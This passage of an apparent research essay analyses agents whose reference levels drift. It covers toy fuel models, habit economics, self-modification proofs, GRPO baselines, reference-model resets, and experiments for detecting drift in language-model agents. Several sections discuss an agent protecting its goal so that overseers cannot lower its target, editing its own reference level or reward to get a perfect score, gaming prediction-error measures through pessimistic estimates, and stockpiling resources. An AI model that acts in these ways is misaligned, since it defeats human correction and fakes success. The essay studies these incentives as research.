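where c is the cost of holding one unit of fuel for one step. A short-sighted agent looks only at the current step. One more unit changes its score by 2(x − r) + c, which is zero when x is 0.5c below r, so it undershoots by 0.5c.

The far-sighted agent also counts what the unit does to r. A unit stored today raises r by 0.1, and because the agent keeps its store a fixed distance below r, it then has to hold an extra 0.1 units at every later step. That costs

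0.1c × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1c × 99 = 9.9c

The agent therefore acts as though each unit cost 10.9c and undershoots by half of that, 5.45c. With a margin of 1, r changes by 0.1 × (1 − undershoot) per step.

| Cost, c | Short-sighted undershoot | Change in r per step | Far-sighted undershoot | Change in r per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.095 | 0.545 | +0.046 |
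| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.075 | 2.725 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10.9 | −0.99 |

When fuel is free, foresight makes no difference. The agent can always meet the new target, so it has no reason to keep that target from rising. When c is between about 0.18 and 2, the short-sighted agent's level rises and the far-sighted agent's falls. Getting better at collecting and storing fuel would lower c, so this restraint weakens as the agent becomes more capable. The restraint also depends on patience, since with c = 0.5, r rises unless the agent counts each step at least 0.97 times as much as the one before.

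The derivation assumes that the agent knows the update rule, plans over an endless future and can set x to any value, and that nothing pulls r back toward its starting value. It also assumes that the penalty for fuel depends on how much the agent holds, rather than on how much it adds. Random errors don't change the result, but a floor at zero does, because without one the formula would eventually reward the agent for holding negative fuel. With a floor and c = 0.5, the far-sighted agent runs its store down from 100 and ends with an empty tank and a reference level of 1. This is a success by the agent's own score, since its penalty is 1 per step instead of about 50, but a failure if it was built to keep 100 units in reserve.

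### Habits and addictions that people foresee

Economists have long used an agent much like the first one. In many models of habit formation, people get utility from consuming more than they are used to, and this habit level tracks their past consumption by the same rule as r. The main difference is that each further unit above the habit level adds a little less utility. Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, implicitly assumed that people ignore how today's consumption affects tomorrow's habit, while Constantinides (1990), in *Habit Formation*, assumed that they take full account of it.

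Suppose a woman has 90 to spend over three periods. Her habit starts at zero and moves halfway toward her consumption each period, and her utility is the logarithm of the amount by which her consumption exceeds her habit.

| Period | Far-sighted spending | Amount above habit | Short-sighted spending | Amount above habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
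| 3 | 47.5 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |

If she ignores the habit, she spreads her money evenly and enjoys it less each time. If she foresees it, she starts low and increases her spending each period. She does better overall, but her habit ends up at 32.5, compared with 26.25 under the short-sighted plan. So foresight delays the rise in her reference level but makes it larger in the end.

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) shows that a rational person whose habit starts low enough should generally plan for consumption to rise over time. A person who starts with a strong habit may do better to break it first. She should do so early in life, before the habit grows and while she has many years left to benefit.

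Foresight can also lead to escalation. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), an addict follows a consistent plan that maximises utility over time. Strong addictions have unstable steady states, from which a small deviation can lead to either a large cumulative rise in consumption or a rapid fall to abstention. If ten cigarettes a day were such a state, a smoker who went up to eleven might keep increasing, while one who cut down to nine might soon quit. The theory also implies that people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly. The philosopher Jon Elster has objected that the theory doesn't fit the ambivalence of many addicts, who wish they had more control over themselves.

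The evidence for habits in ordinary consumption is mixed. Constantinides used habits to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. A person who consumes 100 and is used to 80 would lose half her surplus if her consumption fell by 10, so she is much more wary of risk. But Chapman (2002), in *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, found that the model's explanatory power comes from data before 1948. Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found no evidence of year-to-year habit formation in American households' food spending.

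### How much do people foresee?

Loewenstein and his co-authors argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They call this *projection bias*. In their model, a person's forecast of her future utility is a weighted average of what it will be and what it would be if her tastes didn't change.

In one experiment, office workers chose a snack for the following week. Among those who were hungry and expected to be hungry when the snack came, 78 percent chose an unhealthy one. Among those who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten then too, 26 percent did. Hungry workers who expected to have just eaten when the snack came fell in between, at 42 percent. If the first two figures show people's true tastes in each state, these hungry workers foresaw about 70 percent of the change in their tastes. Workers who had just eaten and expected to be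 hungry foresaw about 60 percent, even though everyone has plenty of experience with hunger.

In another experiment, people who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners guessed $4.39, so both groups predicted a little over half of the actual difference.

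People seem to underestimate longer-lasting changes too. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who were not on dialysis predicted that their quality of life on it would be 0.39, but dialysis patients reported 0.56. The patients might have been using the scale differently, though another study found that more precise scales widened the gap. When researchers followed people waiting for a kidney transplant, those who received one reported a lower quality of life a year later than they had predicted, and those who did not reported a higher one. The pattern has at least one exception, since people expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it.

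Most of this evidence concerns pleasure, ownership or appetite, and doesn't directly measure how well people foresee a rise in the income or possessions they will aim for. A field experiment on gym attendance comes closer, because its participants formed a habit and predicted only part of it.

Loewenstein and colleagues apply projection bias to saving. In their model, a person who partly foresees her habit still spends too much early on. Once she is used to spending more, she revises her plan upward and saves less than she intended. Extra income also becomes more valuable to her, so she might work longer hours or put off retirement. Their proofs of the revised plan and the rising value of income cover only three periods, and the retirement prediction fits poorly with evidence, which they cite, that people forecast their retirement dates fairly well.

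In the fuel model, partial foresight would be enough to stop the rise, at least for some values of the cost c. With c = 0.5 and a margin of 1, the agent needs to expect only about 30 percent of its real effect on r. So people who foresee half of their drift might still hold it back, if they are patient enough and a high standard is hard to maintain.

### Protecting today's level

All these agents judge the future by the reference level they will have then. An agent could judge it by today's level instead. If r is 100 today and rises by 0.1 per step, the agent will hold 110 units after 100 steps, which is 10 above today's level, a squared gap of 100. Ignoring fuel use, the total discounted penalty for letting the drift run is about 19,700. Switching off the update rule would reduce it to zero. If the agent can't do that, it can still stop the drift by storing 99 units instead of 100, since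 99 plus the margin of 1 equals its current reference level. The gap of 1 at every step adds up to a total discounted penalty of 100.

An agent that prevents the drift would be preserving its goal, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects almost any sufficiently powerful AI system to do. For example, an agent that loves books would protect its values from a change that made it want to burn them, because the change would be a disaster by its present values. He allows three exceptions. One is a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, which he considers an obscure case that people probably wouldn't want to build. But an agent that scores x against whatever value of r it currently holds is close to that exception, so his argument doesn't show that it would protect r.

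Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when the argument holds. They consider an agent that can rewrite its utility function at any time and prove three results:

- If the agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how a rewrite would change its later actions, it makes no harmful rewrites.
- If it uses its current function but assumes that its later actions will stay the same, it is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident.
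- If it judges the future by whatever function it will have then, its best move is to adopt one that gives every outcome the top score.

*Model-based Utility Functions* contains an earlier version of the first result, but only for an agent that rewrites itself when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues prove the result for every optimal policy.

The first result carries over only partly to drift. In their model, one part of an action affects the world and a separate part chooses the next utility function, so an agent can keep its old function without giving anything up. The fuel agent's choice of x affects both the world and the next value of r. Unless it can switch off the update rule, it has to give up some accuracy today to keep r where it is, and it may reasonably accept some drift if holding r still would be worse than the drift.

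Protecting r also makes it harder for the people in charge to change it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that foresees changes to its reward function avoids both the user and the function's parameters, and keeps gathering rocks. A fuel agent that blocked upward drift for the same reason would also stop a person from lowering its target from 100 to 50. That conflicts with the proposal by Pihlakas and Three Laws that people should be able to change an agent's setpoints.

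### Lowering the level

An agent that judges the future by its future level has the opposite incentive. If it can edit r directly and fuel carries a penalty, it can set r to zero, empty the tank and get a perfect score. If its reward is x − r, it can lower r as far below zero as its memory allows. Neither change gets it any fuel, so people who want an agent to set its own goals need some protection against such changes. The far-sighted agent with c = 0.5 did something similar without access to its own code, by storing less fuel.

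Lowering r is optimal when it is easier than meeting r and the agent, judging by its present standard, doesn't mind what it gives up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same incentive in systems that can change a person's preferences. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

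Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent that, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. There may be no general way to choose between today's r and tomorrow's either.

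### Stockpiling

The agent can't control some rises in r. Suppose r grows by 1 percent per step whatever the agent does, and the pump can add at most 50 units per step. If the agent pumps only what it needs, it falls behind after about step 390, like the agent with a proportional margin. If it runs the pump at full power from the start and stores the surplus in a second tank, it keeps up until about step 570.

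This is the best plan if pumping and storage are free, because every unit in the second tank will eventually shrink a gap. The surplus must not count toward x, or the agent would overshoot its present target. The agent must also care about meeting its future level, since an agent that judged everything by today's r would have no use for the extra fuel. Finally, supply must run short at some point, because if r rose by only 0.1 per step, the pump would always keep up and stockpiling would gain nothing.

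*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives a more familiar reason for gathering resources. Its chess robot wants money for books and tutors because they would help it win. The fuel agent stockpiles even without a present use for the surplus, because it expects to want more later. If its reference level grows in proportion to the level's current value, the agent runs the pump at full power from the first step, as a maximizer would.

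## Why would a trained system have a moving reference level?

The fuel agent's reference level moves because somebody wrote a rule that moves it. A trained system might acquire a similar rule because it is useful. A moving reference can make a system explore, keep a limited signal informative, or lead a learner to new goals. But some moving references in machine learning belong to the training procedure, and those don't necessarily become part of the finished system's goals.

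### A reason to keep looking

People compare what they get with what they expected and with what they aim for, and both comparisons can make them unhappy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, suggest that the comparisons persist because they speed up learning. They simulated agents whose reward differs from the score that the designer cares about:

reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

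Here r is the score from the latest step, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took, and ρ is an aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The expectation term adapts because Q changes as the agent learns, while the designer chooses ρ. For each kind of world, the researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights with a range of values for ρ, and kept those that produced the highest total r.

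The simplest world is a 7 by 7 grid with walls, a few harmful squares and one square with food. The agent scores 1 point for each step it spends at the food, and it can stay there after finding it. Over 2,500 steps, the best agent that learned from r alone averaged 1,322 points, while the best agent that learned only from r − ρ, with ρ fixed at 0.9, averaged 2,097.

A corridor of four squares with food at the far end shows why. All value estimates start at 0. An agent that learns from r gets 0 in every empty square, so the squares it has visited look no worse than the ones it hasn't, and it wanders. An agent that learns from r − ρ, with ρ at 0.95, gets −0.95 in each empty square. Visited squares then look worse than untried ones, so the agent moves on until it reaches the food, where it gets 0.05 and stays.

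In that corridor, ρ determines when the agent stops searching. Dubey and colleagues note that if ρ were −0.1, the agent would be content in an empty square and would probably never find the food. But ρ doesn't cap the score, because r − ρ keeps rising with r. If the agent came across a square worth 2 points a step, it would learn to prefer that one.

In another version of the grid, the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the agent that learned from r averaged 840 points, and the one that combined the expectation and comparison terms averaged 2,846. An agent that used only the comparison term earned 2,669, so most of the gain came from the fixed level.

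The agent that learns from r is slow to leave because it values the old location so highly. At the fuel agent's discount of 0.99 a step, 1 point a step forever is worth 100, while 0.05 a step is worth 5. Suppose the food disappears and each new experience corrects a tenth of the error in the estimate. The estimate of 100 takes about 700 steps to fall by half, while the estimate of 5 drops below zero in about 50. With the expectation term added, the estimate starts at about 1 and falls even faster.

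The designer held ρ constant in these runs, but another of the paper's simulations shows that a rising level is useful. In it, the agent chooses among ten slot machines whose average payouts wander at random. The best schedule the researchers found starts ρ at 1.5 and raises it by 0.005 at every step. With it, the agent earned 34,609 points on average over 5,000 steps, compared with 30,880 for the best fixed level and 32,220 for no level at all.

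A rising level helps here because the agent updates its estimate only for the machine it plays. An estimate that is 1,000 steps old was made against a level 5 points lower, so machines the agent hasn't played recently gradually look better, and it goes back to check them. By the end, the level ρ is 26.5 while the best machine typically pays about 11, so every payout falls far short of it.

This level rises with time, whether or not the agent succeeds, and the designer found the schedule by trial and error. In a larger grid that returned the agent to the start after each visit to the food, lowering the level worked best. A level that had sped up the early search later made the agent avoid the food, and lowering ρ by 10 percent halfway through fixed this. So the need for exploration gives a designer a reason to adjust the level to suit the environment, but not a general reason to raise it.

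There are other ways to get an agent to explore. With ten machines whose average payouts stayed fixed, a standard algorithm that favours options it is uncertain about earned 4,876 points, while the best schedule for ρ earned 4,796. Dubey and colleagues leave open how an agent might learn its own aspiration level.

### A signal with a limited range

Another reason for a moving reference would apply even to an agent with no need to explore. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) models happiness as a measurement tool for ranking actions. In the model, the best such tool has a reference point that changes over time to match what the individual could achieve. Dubey and colleagues summarise an argument from the same literature, which starts by assuming that happiness has a lowest and a highest level and that the individual can't distinguish levels that are very close together.

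Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can only tell whole numbers apart. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 1,000 berries, each point stands for 100 berries, and she can't tell a patch that yields 340 from one that yields 370. If all the patches she can reach yield between 300 and 400 and the scale covers only that range, each point stands for 10 berries, and the two patches score 4 and 7.

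Eyes adapt to light for the same reason, and it would also apply to a trained system whose internal reward signal had limited range and precision. But it favours a reference level that moves both up and down with the available opportunities. If the forager moves to a poorer valley where harvests run from 100 to 200, her old scale reads 0 for every patch. A ratchet, which can only rise, would keep the scale stuck at 0, so this argument counts against one.

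### Moving on from a mastered goal

In both cases, someone else chose the agent's task. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and proposes that it pick those with the highest *expected prediction error*.

Suppose the goal is to reach a certain room in a maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. With later rewards included, the prediction error at each step is

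δ = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next place) − (estimated value of this place)

Say the room is two steps away, the run ends there and γ is 0.9. The true value at the start is 0.9², or 0.81. The agent's estimates are 0.2 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 0.8 in the room. Its three errors are then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With the usual discounts, they add up to 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.61, which is also 0.81 − 0.2. This happens on every path, because the later estimates cancel in pairs, as the drives did in Keramati and Gutkin's proof. What remains is

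expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

The agent is therefore drawn to goals that it underrates:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit it has reached many times | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A new room it could learn to reach | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A room behind a door it can't open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A room that is farther away than it thinks | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

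An agent that maximised value would go to the exit every time, but Gershman's agent chooses the new room. As it learns the way there, its estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the room gradually stops attracting it, which Gershman calls "quenching". The agent then has to find another goal. Gershman says that it will continually select goals it doesn't yet know how to achieve, and calls the result "truly open-ended learning".

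The estimate acts as a reference level that tracks what the agent can do, but it has no margin, and the next goal need not be bigger than the last. An agent that has learned to stack ten blocks might go on to eleven or learn to open a drawer. How long this continues also depends on the world, since a maze with 50 rooms runs out of new ones. For such cases, Gershman describes a mixed version in which a mastered goal keeps a fraction α of its value. With α at 0.2, the mastered exit is worth 0.18 and the new room, once mastered, is worth 0.12. When there is nothing left to learn, the agent settles at the exit like any maximiser. The agent keeps learning if the world always has something new in it.

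In this scheme, the agent must predict how wrong its own predictions are. If it knew that the new room was worth 0.6, it would have no reason to keep estimating 0.2. Gershman therefore assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes slowly, while the errors add up. The agent also needs a separate way to forecast those errors.

He also argues that an agent would find it hard to game this measure. Making everything rewarding would bring the expected error to zero, and an agent that learned slowly to stay surprised would lose value. An earlier paper, *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015), gives some reason to doubt this. Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness as its prediction error and prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. But they also point out that an agent could stay happy by being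 systematically pessimistic. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent fixes all its estimates at −1. The prediction error is then r − 0.9 + 1, or r + 0.1, which is positive even when the reward is 0.

Daswani and Leike add that this agent would not act sensibly, which supports Gershman. A subtler agent could learn accurate estimates and then subtract 10 from each. Its options would stay in the same order, so it would act as well as before and still always be pleasantly surprised. This is the same trick as the fuel agent lowering r below zero. The measure is hard to game only if the agent can't interfere with how it forms its estimates.

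Gershman reports no experiments and says the scheme is not fully worked out as a practical algorithm, so it is not yet known how well it works in practice. He leaves open which settings would make it work and whether it could handle a vast number of goals. The related system he considers closest is Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias algorithm (2025), in which the agent favours actions with high expected prediction errors. In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues built an agent that sought out situations where its predictions were improving, which kept it from getting stuck where nothing is predictable. Both systems use errors to guide exploration, but this does not show that an agent can keep choosing worthwhile goals indefinitely.

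### A baseline in the training rule

Ordinary training also compares rewards with a moving expectation, but for a different purpose. In policy-gradient methods, a system tries an action, and the training rule makes that action more likely in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline.

Suppose a system chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 10, and action B, which gives a reward of 6, and currently picks each half the time. After each choice, the rule calculates half of (reward − baseline). It adds this amount to the system's preference for A if the system chose A, and subtracts it if the system chose B.

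| Baseline | Change in preference after A | Change after B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 100 | −45 | +47 | +1 |

With a baseline of 100, both actions fall far short, but the average change in preference is the same as with a baseline of 8. The individual changes are much noisier, and the preference swings back and forth from trial to trial instead of moving in the right direction every time, as it does with a baseline of 8.

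The same thing happens with any number of actions. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and let ∇ stand for the effect of a small change in the system's parameters. The baseline b contributes, on average,

Σ π(a) × b × ∇log π(a) = b × ∇Σ π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may vary from one situation to another, and Gershman gives the rule in that form, but it must not depend on the action that the system takes.

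Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose a correct answer to a maths question gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Early in training, 2 of 8 answers are correct, so the baseline is 0.25 and a correct answer counts as +0.75. Later, 6 of the 8 are correct, so the baseline is 0.75 and a correct answer counts as only +0.25.

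The baseline has tripled, but the rule still requires nothing better than a correct answer. Once all 8 answers are correct, each one scores 0 against the baseline and the question stops changing the model. The model doesn't see the baseline, which isn't used after training. So a rising group average shows that the model has improved, but it isn't evidence that the model wants more than before.

This baseline isn't quite independent of the action, because each answer's own reward is part of the average. With 8 answers, this makes the average update seven-eighths as large but doesn't change its direction. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group, which changes how much weight each question gets.

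Subtracting ρ did affect Dubey and colleagues' agents, because they compared estimates that all started at 0, and the subtraction changed which squares looked worth visiting. The cancellation above concerns the average update for a system that acts in a given way. Extra noise could still change the result of a whole training run.

### A reward for beating one's own record

An agent is more likely to acquire a moving reference level when its own actions move that level and its later rewards depend on where the level is. Suppose a system plays ten rounds of a game, can score any whole number from 0 to 10 in each, and earns one point every time it beats its best score so far. If it scores 10 in the first round, it earns one point and can't earn any more, whereas if it raises its score by one each round, from 1 to 10, it earns ten points.

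The best strategy is to beat the record by as little as possible. The system therefore has to remember its record and aim one above it, which matches the fuel model's fixed margin with no recovery. The record can't cancel out as a baseline does, because a high score now makes later points harder to earn. The rule has become part of how the system acts, so it can persist after training ends and the points stop.

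A small change to the reward removes the incentive to improve gradually. If the reward is the number of points by which the system beats its record, a system starting from a record of 0 earns 10 in total whether it scores 10 at once or climbs there one point at a time. A system that always does its best gives up no reward and doesn't need to remember its record. If early points count for more, it does better than one that climbs gradually.

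Even with the original reward, training may produce a system that scores 1 in round one, 2 in round two and so on, which would also earn all ten points without keeping track of any record. If the game began with a record of 6, this system would still score 1, while one that tracked the record would aim for 7. Among existing rewards, learning-progress rewards, such as those of Oudeyer and colleagues, are the most similar to this game. They reward improvement, so an agent can benefit from knowing how well it already does at each task.

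### Replacing the reference model

Language-model training often has another reference, which is a whole model. The training rule subtracts a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training:

objective = reward − β × divergence

The divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model stays the same, the penalty pulls the current model back toward its starting point, like recovery in the fuel model.

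That pull can stall training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, this happens after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence dominates the objective. ProRL, a method Liu and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same remedy. When the researchers simply extended a training run, its scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, suddenly dropped. In other runs, performance levelled off while the divergence rose sharply. Replacing the reference model and clearing the optimizer's memory of past updates restored stability and let training continue.

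Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, so the penalty limits how far the model can move within a stage but no longer limits how far it can move in total. Suppose a rewarded kind of answer starts with a probability of 1 percent, and training can multiply its odds by 5 before the penalty cancels the reward.

| Stages completed | Same reference model throughout | New reference model after each stage |
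|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 56% |
| 4 | 5% | 86% |

If every stage runs until the reward and the penalty balance, four stages have the same effect as one stage with a quarter of the penalty. With enough stages, it is as though there were no penalty. The fuel model would behave similarly if somebody moved r₀ up to the current r each time r settled.

But the training constraint is drifting here, not the goal. The reward for a correct answer is the same in every stage, and replacing the reference model gives the system no reason to want anything beyond a correct answer. The permitted distance from the original model grows. That can still matter for safety, because a developer might rely on the penalty to preserve some habit of the original model, and the limit resets at every stage.

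### Diminishing returns as a limit

Allostatic ideas can also serve the opposite purpose, making an action worth less each time an agent repeats it. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes this as "hormetic alignment", named after hormesis, the pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms.

One proposal starts from opponent-process theory in psychology, in which a pleasant event sets off a brief good feeling followed by a weaker but longer-lasting bad one. If the events are far apart, the good feelings outweigh the bad. If they come in quick succession, the bad feelings pile up faster than they fade. Under this proposal, an AI system predicts the total of these feelings in the people it works for and uses it to decide how often to repeat an action.

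Henry and his co-authors use the example of an AI system that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. In one simulation, the total benefit is greatest at 0.015 paperclips a minute, or about one an hour, and falls to zero at 0.025. In another, the office needs a single batch, for which the best size is 5 and the limit is 12. Because they decided beforehand how many paperclips the office needed and adjusted one parameter until the curve peaked there, the simulations show that the model can represent a sensible limit, but not that it can discover one.

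Finding limits for less familiar actions would require measuring how quickly people's good and bad feelings fade, and according to the paper, little research has done this. With some parameter settings, the benefit also stays positive however often the system repeats the action, so designers would have to rule those settings out. The researchers have tested a related tool, which limits how much harmful content a recommendation system shows, but only in simulations.

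The paper claims to solve the case of the paperclip maximiser. Its frequency limit would prevent a sudden conversion of everything into paperclips, but a system that stayed just under 0.025 paperclips a minute could make nearly 36 a day, or about 13,000 a year, for as long as it ran. The goal limits the rate of production but not the total, though an office may want this if it regularly needs to replace lost paperclips.

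The limit can also move. Henry and his co-authors note that greater demand makes each additional paperclip more valuable, which raises the limit. If the system could persuade the office to use more paperclips, it would raise its own limit by succeeding, as the two-rule thermostat does. Diminishing returns would then slow each burst of production, but the limit would keep rising.

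## How could upward drift be detected from behaviour?

Suppose a fuel agent used to keep 100 units in its store and now keeps 150. Its reference level may have risen, but at least four other changes could have the same result.

An agent that used to stop at 100 units and now stops at 150 may have a less sensitive fuel gauge, so that 150 units now read as 100. Its motivation to close the gap may also have grown. The short-sighted agent with a penalty of c for each unit held stopped 0.5c below its reference level, r. If it multiplied the squared gap by a weight w, it would stop c/(2w) below r. With r at 160 and c at 120, it would stop at 100 units when w is 1 and at 150 when w is 6. The agent may instead have learned that more is attainable, for example that a tank it believed to hold 100 units holds 150. Or it may have aimed for 150 all along, but previously had a pump that couldn't outpace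 a leak once the store reached 100.

| Explanation | Behaviour when it had 100 units | What would make the old and new agents stop at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Its reference level rose | Idle | None of the changes below |
| Its gauge became less sensitive | Idle | An accurate gauge for both |
| Its motivation grew | Idle, but takes more if fuel gets cheaper | Free fuel for both |
| It learned that more is attainable | Idle, but takes more once it knows the tank's size | The same information for both |
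| A high level came within reach | Still pumping | The same pump for both |

An agent that was still pumping at 100 units had not yet reached any reference level, so a later rise in its store is no evidence that the level moved. It may not have a reference level, since an agent with an open-ended goal would also have kept pumping.

### Comparing two copies of one agent

Researchers who didn't save last month's agent can still copy today's agent and treat the copies differently. One copy has 100 units for 200 steps, while the other has 150 for the same period. Both then start again from 80 units with the same pump, fuel price, gauge and tank, and the researchers compare the levels at which the copies stop.

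An open supply of fuel may not be enough to raise an agent's reference level. If the level only tracks what the agent has attained, the agent would stay at 100 units and leave the extra fuel alone, so its level would not rise. Researchers would have to fill its store to 150 and stop it from burning the surplus. If the level is instead set a margin above what the agent has attained, an open supply would let the agent reach one target after another. The steady copy would then need a restriction, such as a tank that holds only 100 units, or its level would climb too. Since nobody knows beforehand which rule an agent follows, it makes sense to run both versions of the test.

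The numbers in the next table are invented. They are averages over 20 copies of each kind, because copies of a language model can respond differently to the same situation. Each row uses fresh copies saved at the end of the 200 steps, so that no test affects the next.

| Conditions in the final test | Steady copies stop at | Plenty copies stop at |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 128 |
| Accurate gauge | 98 | 128 |
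| Free fuel | 100 | 130 |
| Both know that the tank holds 300 | 98 | 128 |
| All three changes together | 100 | 130 |

The difference of 30 units remains after every change, so a raised reference level is the best explanation here. If free fuel had brought both groups to 130, stronger motivation would have explained the difference. The last row is included because two causes could each explain part of the difference.

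Starting some copies at 200 units would also be useful. A copy with a reference level of 130 should add nothing and let its store fall to 130. One that keeps adding fuel either has a much higher level than the main test suggested or isn't regulating the store.

### Changing the size of a unit

An agent might seem to have a higher reference level when it has only formed a habit of placing a certain number of orders. Suppose fuel comes in canisters of 1, 5 or 10 units. A copy that starts with 80 units and aims for 130 needs 50, 10 or 5 canisters, depending on their size. A copy that starts with 80 and always orders ten canisters will end up with 90, 130 or 180 units. If researchers used only 5-unit canisters, both copies would end up with 130 units and the researchers would not notice the difference.

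Very small canisters can also help to distinguish a raised reference level from a duller gauge, as very small doses did in the theory of cocaine escalation. Suppose an agent with an empty tank considers one order at a time and values it by how much it reduces the squared gap between the reference level and the gauge reading. If the reference level is 100, the first unit is worth 100² − 99², or 199. If the level has risen to 130, the same unit is worth 259. If instead the gauge has dulled so that 130 units read as 100, the unit is worth only about 153. With a fee of 180 per order, only the agent with the dull gauge would not place the first order. With a fee of 220, only the agent with the raised level would place it. But an agent whose motivation had grown by 30 percent would also value the unit at about 259, so this test can't replace the one with free fuel.

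### Scarcity and repeated cycles

To see whether the level comes back down, researchers could return some of the copies that had plenty to ordinary supply and let them rest. These copies can meet their new level, so tracking leaves it unchanged and any fall must come from recovery. If the copies also have a margin, the level may keep rising during the rest. Researchers could put other copies through a period of scarcity, holding their stores well below their new level. Tracking would then lower the level in addition to any recovery, so a faster fall under scarcity than at rest would be evidence of tracking.

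A single rise after a period of plenty could be a one-time reset or part of a ratchet, and telling them apart takes several cycles. In this second set of invented numbers, each period of plenty holds the store 50 units above the copy's latest stopping level, and each period of scarcity holds it 50 units below that level.

| Type of drift | Start | Plenty | Scarcity | Plenty | Scarcity | Plenty | Scarcity |
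|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reset | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Tracking | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Ratchet | 100 | 130 | 120 | 150 | 140 | 170 | 160 |

The supply that counts as plenty has to grow with the agent's stopping level. If it were always 150 units, a ratchet without a margin would stall at 150, and the researchers might mistake the limit of their experiment for a ceiling in the agent.

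Three cycles can't show that a ratchet has no limit. Net gains of 20, 10 and 5 suggest that the level will settle, but shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as they did for the agent that tracked its lifetime average. Observing behaviour for a limited time can show that a level is rising and how fast, but telling whether it will rise forever without limit requires some knowledge of the rule that sets it.

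### Context, memory and weights

Drift in a language-model agent could be in its context, its saved notes or its weights. The context is the record of the session so far, which the model reads and which can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so drift in them would come from further training.

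Researchers can test for drift in the context by giving the same model two histories, one steady and one with plenty, and then the same final test. If a difference in the results disappears when they delete the histories, it was in the context. To test for drift in stored memory, they can start new sessions with each copy's notes and then swap the notes. If the high stopping level moves with the notes, they may be able to find the line responsible and delete it. To test for drift in the weights, they can train two copies from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), with plenty in only one training run, and test both with an empty context and no notes.

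*Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) includes some of these manipulations in a research plan for language models that overshoot their targets. Pihlakas suggests cutting the message history, returning to an earlier save point, and showing the model only the latest state. He also suggests asking each diagnostic question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that it doesn't influence the rest of the run. One of his warnings also applies to the fuel test. A model with no history might infer its earlier behaviour from a badly overfilled store and overfill it further. The test therefore has to return the store to its starting level as well as delete the history.

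### Language models that overshoot a target

None of the published experiments described below gave copies of an agent different amounts of something and then compared where they stopped. The experiment closest to a fuel store is in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised 2026), which tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on several simple tasks. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

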